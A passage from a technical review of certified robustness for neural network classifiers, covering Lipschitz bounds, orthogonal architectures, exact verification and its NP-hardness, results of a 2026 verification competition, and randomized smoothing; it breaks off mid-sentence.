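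Both formulas divide the margin by a measure of sensitivity, so a large margin alone does not guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes both the margin and $L$ ten times larger, so the certified radius does not change.

### Why the bound on L is usually too large

Virmaux and Scaman (2018) showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers instead. If one layer amplifies changes by a factor of at most $L_1$ and the next by at most $L_2$, together they amplify changes by at most $L_1 L_2$. For a linear layer, the $\ell_2$ constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart.

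The product is always a valid bound, but a network reaches it only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For a chain of ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million, while the true constant is still 1.

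Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect in an ordinarily trained convolutional network for 28×28 images. The product was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, which was their estimate of the true constant. Their search may have missed steeper places, so the product may have been less than 40 times too large. The median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one brightness step in nine pixels. The median size of change an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times as large. Most of that gap came from the product. Replacing the global constant with one for the neighbourhood of each image would have gained only another 13% or so.

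Virmaux and Scaman calculated a tighter estimate by also taking into account how neighbouring layers line up. For a ten-layer convolutional network, their estimate was five times smaller than the product. Semidefinite programs use the fact that the slope of a ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they give the least conservative bounds of any polynomial-time method, but they become impractical for the deep and wide networks that people use.

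### The example network on a disc and on a square

In the two-neuron example, the product happens to be exact. The first layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$, whose squared length is $2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, so the layer stretches every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The ReLUs have a constant of 1. The movement is $h_1 + h_2$, and its weight vector $(1, 1)$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. The margin's $\ell_2$ constant is therefore at most $\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2} = 2$.

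Within a distance $r$ of the origin, the movement is at most $2r$. It is exactly $2r$ at the point $(r, 0)$, so the bound is exact on a disc. It certifies the decision for every $\ell_2$ budget below 1.25, which is the true limit. On the disc of radius 1, the bound is 2, compared with 2.41 from backward substitution.

The original perturbation set was a square, and its corners lie at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. To cover them, the $\ell_2$ certificate has to use a disc of radius $\sqrt{2}$, on which the bound is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. That is more than the starting margin of 2.5, so certification fails, even though the achievable movement on the square is only 2. All of the slack of 0.83 comes from enlarging the perturbation set. The point $(1.41, 0)$ really does have a movement of 2.83, but it lies outside the square. (The linear relaxations, which worked with the square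 itself, did slightly worse and gave 3.)

The enlargement is much greater in higher dimensions. An $\ell_2$ certificate would need a radius of $0.1\sqrt{784} = 2.8$ to cover an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 on a 784-pixel image.

Measuring sensitivity in the $\ell_\infty$ distance avoids the enlargement, but here the product of the layers' constants is again larger than the margin's exact constant. The exact $\ell_\infty$ constant is 2, which would certify the square. For this distance, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. That sum is 2 for both layers, so the product is 4, the same bound as with intervals.

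### Networks built to have a constant of 1

The first layer of the example doesn't make the product bound any looser, because it stretches all directions equally. Researchers build whole networks on this principle. An orthogonal matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so a chain of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to obtain such layers: a penalty during training, a formula that always yields an orthogonal matrix, and an optimiser that keeps the matrix orthogonal at every step.

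The simplest method is to penalize weight matrices that are not orthogonal. Parseval networks, an early design, add a multiple of $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ to the training loss for each weight matrix $W$. This term is the sum of the squared entries of $W^\top W - I$, and it is zero exactly when $W$ is orthogonal. Because training also has to reduce the classification loss, the weights end up only close to orthogonal, and the Lipschitz constant is not guaranteed to be 1.

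With a formula, the optimiser adjusts free parameters, and the network computes its weights from them. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built a network called BRONet from layers of the form

$$W = I - 2P, \qquad P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,$$

where $V$ is a free matrix with more rows than columns. $P$ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of $V$ span, so $P^\top = P$ and $P^2 = P$. It follows that $W^\top W = I - 4P + 4P^2 = I$, whatever the values in $V$. In geometric terms, $W$ reverses the part of a vector that lies in that space and keeps the rest, so the length stays the same. The price is that the formula becomes part of the network, and training has to evaluate and differentiate it at every step.

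Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, took the third route. Their weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, the exponential of a matrix $A$ with $A^\top = -A$. Because the steps are small, the first few terms of the exponential series are usually accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, the method replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. Hu and colleagues also proved that, with a stride of 1 and wrap-around edges, a convolution filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions, and combines neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices.

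A ReLU activation has a constant of 1, but it shrinks many distances by discarding negative values, which leaves the network less sensitive than the constraint allows. Many of these networks instead use MaxMin, which takes values in pairs and returns the larger, then the smaller. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged.

How much the constraint limits a network in principle is only partly known. Brau and colleagues report that some architectures with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant as closely as desired on a bounded set. They know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with many logits.

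### Training for large margins

With $L = 1$ the certified radius is $m(x)/\sqrt{2}$, so it depends only on the margin. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two classifiers. For ResNet-56, an ordinary network with 56 layers, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average of roughly 146 per unit. The other network had $L = 1$ and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. That margin is 30 times smaller, but it can't fall faster than 1.41 per unit, so the nearest input with a different decision is more than three times as far away.

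Ordinary training doesn't optimize for margins that are large relative to $L$. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore added $\sqrt{2}\,c\,L$ to every rival logit during training, where $c$ is the radius they wanted to certify, so that an example counts as correctly classified only if the correct class leads by at least that amount. For the network with 28×28 images, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. The layer product also became much more accurate, falling from 40 times the estimated constant to about 1.4 times, because $L$ is part of the loss and training reduces it.

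The gain comes with lower accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, a larger network reached a median certified radius above 0.08 but an accuracy of 86%, compared with 98% for a similar network with ordinary training. If $c$ is large enough, the best solution is a network that ignores its input.

A large margin on one image can also limit the margin on another. Suppose two images at a distance $D$ belong to different classes, and a network with a constant of 1 classifies them correctly with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$. Between the first image and the second, the first class's lead over the second class has to fall from at least $m_1$ to at most $-m_2$. It can fall by no more than $\sqrt{2}\,D$, so $m_1 + m_2 \le \sqrt{2}\,D$. Lai and colleagues give a statistical argument that, similarly, the margins across a whole dataset cannot all grow indefinitely if the network's constant is small.

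Their logit annealing loss therefore gives less weight to examples that already have a large margin, which leaves more capacity for the others. The gains on CIFAR-100 were modest. The median certified radius was 0.284, compared with 0.275 for an earlier loss that keeps rewarding larger margins and 0.258 for standard training of the same kind of network. The radii also varied less than with the earlier loss.

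### Current certified accuracies

The table gives certified accuracy in percent for three $\ell_2$ budgets. All the networks except LipNeXt on ImageNet were also trained on synthetic images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
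| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These budgets are small. The largest, 108/255, lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by just under two brightness steps if the change is spread evenly. For an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model, which reached 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% ordinary accuracy. The earlier Lipschitz network they compare it with reached 14.2% certified accuracy and 18.8% ordinary accuracy.

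Earlier networks of this kind stopped improving at fairly small sizes, and LipNeXt's main advance is that it keeps improving as it gets larger. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, however, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL, an older network, still has higher certified accuracy at that budget, 49.0%, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

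The certificate takes little computation, which makes it practical for models with very large outputs. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. The Lipschitz bound limits the total change in the output, so flipping one pixel's class leaves less change available for flipping others. If pixel $i$ has a certified radius of $R_i$, an attacker who can change the input by at most $\epsilon$ can flip a set of pixels only if their values of $R_i^2$ add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and a radius of 0.1 at every pixel, the attacker can flip at most 100 pixels out of about a million. The bound is still conservative, because it allows for output changes that no allowed input produces. Computing it takes less than a tenth of a second for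 a 1024×1024 image. Massena and colleagues found this about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing, a sampling method that itself amounts to a Lipschitz bound on an averaged classifier.

### Attention has no global constant

Transformers don't fit this scheme because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces the vector at each position in a sequence with a weighted average over all positions, and the weights depend on products of the vectors.

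The sequence of three numbers $t$, $s$ and $-s$ shows the problem. Let the output at the first position be the average of the three, with each number $v$ weighted in proportion to $e^{tv}$. At $t = 0$ all the weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope of the output with respect to $t$ there is $(1 + 2s^2)/3$, which is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. With $s = 100$, raising $t$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to almost 100. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, no single $L$ covers all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this for standard dot-product attention generally in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. When the vector at one position is zero, the sensitivity there grows with the variance of the vectors at the other positions.

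A constant does exist if the inputs stay within a fixed range. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the known bounds on it grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence, and a larger constant means a smaller certified radius. Kim and colleagues proposed a variant of attention that computes the attention weights from squared distances instead of products and uses one shared matrix where standard attention has two. It has a global constant, but their $\ell_2$ bound on it grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because its constant is hard to control. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The layer-by-layer bounds of the previous section are still possible, because they need to hold only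 on one perturbation set at a time.

### A sampled estimate of sensitivity is not a bound

For networks not designed to have low sensitivity, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that measures the sensitivity near each input instead of bounding it. The underlying theory is sound. If the lead over a rival class has a gradient of length at most $G$ everywhere within some distance of the input, then dividing the lead by $G$ gives a safe radius, up to that distance. CLEVER estimates $G$ from samples. It computes the gradient at 1,024 random points around the input, keeps the largest length, and repeats this 500 times. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, and uses the fitted limit as $G$.

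If the samples miss a steep region, the estimate of $G$ may be too small and the supposedly safe radius too large. Such cases appeared when Weng and colleagues compared the scores of three ImageNet classifiers with the smallest changes that two attacks had found. For Inception-v3, one of the attacks succeeded within the CLEVER radius on up to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, compared with at most 4% for the other two networks. The distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images, but a good fit does not rule out a steep region that all the samples missed.

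*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. If each pixel value is rounded to the nearest of 255 levels before it enters a vulnerable network, the network behaves almost exactly as before and is about as easy to attack. But its output now changes only in jumps as the input varies, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so the theory doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which restore the constant but can be so narrow that the samples almost never land on one. He wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Rounding inside a computer can also flatten gradients unintentionally, and CLEVER's score doesn't show when this has happened.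 Some programs meant to produce real certificates have also underestimated $L$, because a common algorithm for finding a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below.

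## Exact verification and what it costs

Interval, linear and Lipschitz bounds can all fail to certify a stable decision. For a ReLU network, an exact verifier can settle these cases by splitting the problem into parts until each part is simple enough for a proof or yields a counterexample. But every neuron can double the number of parts.

### A finite set of linear cases

A ReLU is active when it passes on its input $z$ and inactive when it returns zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, each logit is a linear function of the network's input. The network inputs that produce those states satisfy one linear inequality per ReLU, $z \ge 0$ if it is active and $z \le 0$ if it is inactive. An $\ell_\infty$ budget adds more linear inequalities, so finding the largest movement against one rival class is a linear program, which can be solved exactly. The largest result over all combinations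 of ReLU states and all rival classes is the achievable movement $D^*$.

A network with $k$ ReLUs has up to $2^k$ cases, but a verifier can often skip most of them. Only unstable neurons, whose inputs can take either sign on the perturbation set, add cases. If 20 of a network's 10,000 neurons are unstable, there are at most about a million cases, and some of those contain no inputs.

### Mixed-integer programming

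A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. To describe an unstable ReLU with input $z$ between $l$ and $u$, it uses a variable $b$ that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The output $h$ must satisfy

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,b, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - b).$$

If $b = 1$, the last condition becomes $h \le z$, which together with the second forces $h = z$. If $b = 0$, the third condition forces $h = 0$. The program therefore describes the network exactly, and its solution is $D^*$.

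A solver begins by letting every $b$ take any value from 0 to 1. This allows $h$ to take exactly the values in the triangle from the linear relaxation, so the first bound for the example network is again 3. The solver then picks one $b$, solves the problem again with $b = 0$ and with $b = 1$, and repeats this with the remaining variables in each branch.

The limits $l$ and $u$ greatly affect the running time. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a commercial solver with an encoding that replaces both limits with one very large constant $M$. The encoding is correct as long as no neuron's value exceeds $M$, but it makes the first relaxation very loose. With $M = 100$, the first bound on movement in the example is 101 instead of 3. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that it first computes tight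 limits with alpha-CROWN.

### Branch and bound

Specialised verifiers search the same tree of cases but usually bound each branch with backward substitution instead of a linear program. They start with a bound for the whole perturbation set. If it is too large to certify the decision, they choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two branches, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Fixing the neuron removes its relaxation, which usually tightens the bounds. They drop any branch whose bound is below the starting margin and split the others again. They certify the decision once no branches remain.

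In the example network, the starting margin is 2.5, the ReLU inputs are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between $-1$ and 1.

| Branch | Upper bound on movement as a formula | Its largest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 |
| $z_1 \le 0$ | $(x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$ | 2 |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | $(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2 + 2)/2$ | 3 |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |
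| $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |

Splitting the first ReLU certifies the branch where it is inactive, because the bound there is 2, which is below 2.5. In the other branch the bound is still 3, reached at $(1, 1)$, where the second ReLU's true output is 0 but its upper line gives 1. Splitting the second ReLU in this branch lowers the bound to 2 in both parts, so the decision is certified. The proof needs three final branches instead of four because the branch where the first ReLU is inactive didn't need a second split.

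A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the square into strips at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 0.5$, backward substitution gives bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 for the three strips, which also certifies the decision even though the last bound still has a slack of 0.4. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs. On an image with thousands of pixel values, halving the range of one pixel usually changes little. PyRAT, another verifier in the competition, splits the inputs for small problems and the neurons for larger ReLU networks.

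If a verifier keeps splitting neurons, it eventually reaches branches where every ReLU is fixed. A linear program then either proves that the decision holds on that branch or finds an input that breaks it. Katz and colleagues used essentially this argument to prove that their method is complete.

#### Which neuron to split, and how tightly to bound

The order of the splits can greatly affect how many branches the proof needs. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* that finding the split that minimises the error of the linear relaxation is itself NP-hard. Verifiers therefore use quick estimates to choose splits. Filtered smart branching, a rule that alpha-beta-CROWN has used, scores each neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound. A bad estimate wastes time but can't make the proof wrong, because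 the two branches cover the whole perturbation set whichever neuron the verifier splits.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of branches but take longer to compute. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio use semidefinite programs in each branch and show that splitting can reduce the slack to zero (*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*). The most successful tools mostly use looser bounds that a graphics processor can compute for many branches at once. Anderson and colleagues point out that one relaxation treating several ReLUs jointly is tighter than the triangle relaxation but performs worse overall inside branch and bound.

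### Why no known method is fast on every network

The 3-SAT problem explains why exact verification is hard. The task is to decide whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" holds if at least one of its three parts is true. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. If one exists, P = NP, which most researchers doubt.

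Any 3-SAT instance can be turned into a question about a classifier's robustness. Give each variable an input $x_j$ between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and build a network with the margin

$$m = \sum_{\text{clauses } i} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{variables } j} \big(x_j - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_j - 1)\big).$$

For the clause above, $s_i = a + (1 - b) + c$. The first sum is zero only if every $s_i$ is at least 1. Each term of the second sum is zero at $x_j = 0$ and $x_j = 1$ and positive in between. The margin is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly at the inputs that solve the 3-SAT instance. If every input starts at 0.5, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.5, and a tie counts as a failure, then the decision is stable exactly when the instance has no solution.

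Katz and colleagues used a similar construction to prove that verification is NP-complete. Their result concerns the general problem of deciding, for any ReLU network and any linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, whether some input satisfies them all. (The formula they print to exclude values between 0 and 1 also lets 0.5 through, but terms like those in the second sum above repair the proof.)

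Approximate answers can be hard to guarantee too. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied $\ell_1$ budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Let $r_0$ be the size of the smallest change that alters the decision, and suppose an algorithm certifies a radius $r \le r_0$. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee for every ReLU network with $n$ neurons that

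$$\frac{r_0}{r} \;\le\; (1 - o(1)) \ln n,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9, although the theorem describes what happens as networks grow and not any one size.

The proof uses the set cover problem, which is finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Each set is assigned one network input, which starts at zero. The network's output becomes positive only if the inputs that have risen almost to 1 belong to sets that together contain every element. The smallest $\ell_1$ change that makes the output positive is therefore close to the smallest number of sets, and earlier work showed that set cover is hard to approximate within this ratio. The theorem does not apply to $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

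### What hardness means for a given network

Both worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, assuming P and NP differ, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. On small networks, for example, the fast bounds in the same paper by Weng and colleagues were within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum. Computing them was more than 10,000 times faster than finding that minimum with Reluplex, the exact verifier that Katz and colleagues built.

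Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Splitting every ReLU into its active and inactive cases would give up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations per network. Reluplex instead lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the correct value for its input while it searches for a solution, and splits the ReLU only if repeated corrections fail. Many ReLUs never needed splitting, and the team proved several properties of the networks, including that they always report no conflict when another aircraft is far enough away.

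The original running times on these networks ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems based on them, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The competition also included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT instances with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of these, even though this kind of construction is used to prove that exact verification is hard.

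The difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. Relusplitter, a program that generates competition problems, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The property to prove is unchanged but harder to verify. A long running time therefore doesn't imply that a decision is close to failing.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on shared problems with fixed time limits. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. The 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for formed the regular track, with 3,373 problems, and the other six formed an extended track with 245. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits within a benchmark usually added up to six hours or less.

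The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as one with 1,080. A tool gets no extra points for speed as long as it meets the time limit.

| Tool | Score in the regular track (maximum 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
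| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (ninth place) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems in the regular track and also had the top score in the extended track. It had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

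SuperSimple gives some idea of how much splitting helps. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and if they fail it stops instead of splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the benchmarks, and the designers of several benchmarks had removed problems that CROWN could solve alone.

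#### From a hundred parameters to 138 million

The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. No tool proved any property of three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. These networks restrict most of their weights to 1 or $-1$ and also round internal values to 1 or $-1$. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 properties, and the other nine remained open. Size is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. The type of network also matters, and so does the budget, since a small enough budget leaves few neurons unstable even in a very large network.

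The benchmark included vision transformers only in a much reduced form. Its two models had two and three layers, three attention heads, and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while the original base-size vision transformer has 12 layers, 12 heads and about 86 million parameters. The models also used batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step once training is over, instead of the standard layer normalisation, which rescales the values at each position. They classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the input changes were limited to one brightness step per pixel value.

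Attention is not piecewise linear, so splitting can tighten its bounds but never produces a finite list of linear cases. With 100 seconds per problem, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result may not be reliable, because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. This benchmark would be unlikely to reveal whether a tool certifies unstable decisions, because its designers had removed the images for which an attack succeeded.

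### Two networks that timeouts leave unranked

One benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, consists of problems from networks trained to be certifiable. Before the competition, its designer ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In total, 2,994 runs reached the limit. Those runs alone would take almost 35 days on a single machine.

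Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. They have the same seven-layer design, but one has wider layers. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| Wider | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |

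The lower end of each range is correct if every timed-out decision is unstable, and the upper end if every one is correct and stable. The remaining images don't widen the range, because each one is either misclassified or has a known counterexample.

By certified accuracy, the standard network leads by 5.76 percentage points. But its whole range lies inside that of the wider network, so the results don't establish which of the two is more robust. Suppose a share $p$ of the standard network's timeouts and a share $q$ of the wider network's timeouts are stable. The wider network is then more robust if

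$$60.28 + 14.33\,q \;>\; 66.04 + 6.58\,p.$$

If the same share of each network's timeouts is stable, the wider network leads when that share exceeds about 74%. If none of the standard network's timeouts are stable, the wider network leads with 41% of its own stable. If all of the standard network's are stable, the wider network needs 87%. The figures don't show the actual shares. The attack that alpha-beta-CROWN ran on these images failed, which is some reason to expect that many are stable, but it could also have failed because the counterexamples were hard to find.

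The competition couldn't settle the question, because it used only ten images for each of the six networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN had already solved 42 of these 60 problems within 1,000 seconds and had timed out on the other 18. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, it solved 38, more than any other tool.

At a budget of 8/255, only about 1.3% of runs timed out for each width. The ranges are much narrower, at 35.49% to 36.83% for the standard network and 34.60% to 35.92% for the wider one, but still overlap slightly.

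## Certificates estimated by random sampling

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, whereas the methods so far derive their bounds from its weights. It adds random noise to the input many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The certificate applies to this voting classifier, not to the original network. Because the method makes no assumptions about the network, it works for models of any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a certified defence, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest radius of input change that can be certified from the vote shares.

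### The radius and the worst base classifier

Call the underlying network the base classifier $f$. The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. A class's vote share at $x$ is the probability that $f(x + \eta)$ returns that class, and the smoothed classifier $g(x)$ returns the class with the largest share. If class A leads with a share of $p_A$ and no other class has more than $p_B$, then $g$ returns A at every input within an $\ell_2$ distance of less than

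$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function.

To derive this, suppose an attacker shifts the input by a vector $\delta$ of length $r$. The cloud of noisy copies keeps its shape and moves by $\delta$. We know that the base classifier assigns A to a region holding a share $p_A$ of the original cloud, but we don't know the region's shape. The worst case is the region that holds the smallest share of the shifted cloud. At a point $z$, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original is

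$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. Points far back against the shift lose the most density, so the worst region for A consists of the points furthest back, as many as it takes to make up the share $p_A$. (This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics.) The region is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$, at a signed distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The shift moves the cloud's centre towards that boundary by $r$, so A's share falls to

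$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument, the rival gains most if its region is a half-space at the far end, and its share then rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. A still has the larger share when $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma$, which gives $r < R$.

The two half-spaces don't overlap, because $p_A + p_B \le 1$, so a single base classifier can return class A on one and class B on the other. For that classifier, a shift slightly longer than $R$ changes the vote, so no larger radius can be proved from the two shares alone. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the radius is 0.73.

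If there are only two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The decision can also use a threshold other than a majority. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that flags content as unsafe when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The radius for a flagged input is then $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. Lowering the threshold makes flags harder to remove, but the filter also flags more harmless content. For $p_A = 0.9$, lowering $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the radius from $1.28\sigma$ to $2.56\sigma$.

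### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can compute a large network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Classify $n$ new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. The bound exceeds the true share with a probability of at most $\alpha$, usually 0.1%.
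4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be new because a class may have led the first batch partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overestimate its share. The last step assumes that a single rival got all the votes A did not get, which is safe but can be pessimistic.

The failure probability applies to each certificate separately, so a run over 10,000 test images may produce up to ten false certificates on average. Smoothing is therefore sound only with high probability, which Brau and colleagues name as one of its two main drawbacks. The other is the computation needed to classify so many copies.

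A user who needs only the class, not a radius, can use far fewer copies. The prediction procedure returns the leading class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. For an ImageNet model with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. An attacker can exploit abstention, however. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the top two shares close to one half each, so that the procedure usually abstains even though the smoothed classifier's true decision stays the same.

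### The cap from a finite number of votes

Suppose all $n$ copies receive the same class. If the true share is $p$, this happens with probability $p^n$, so the confidence bound is the value of $p$ for which $p^n = \alpha$. The largest radius the procedure can return is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

At 99.9% confidence, this gives:

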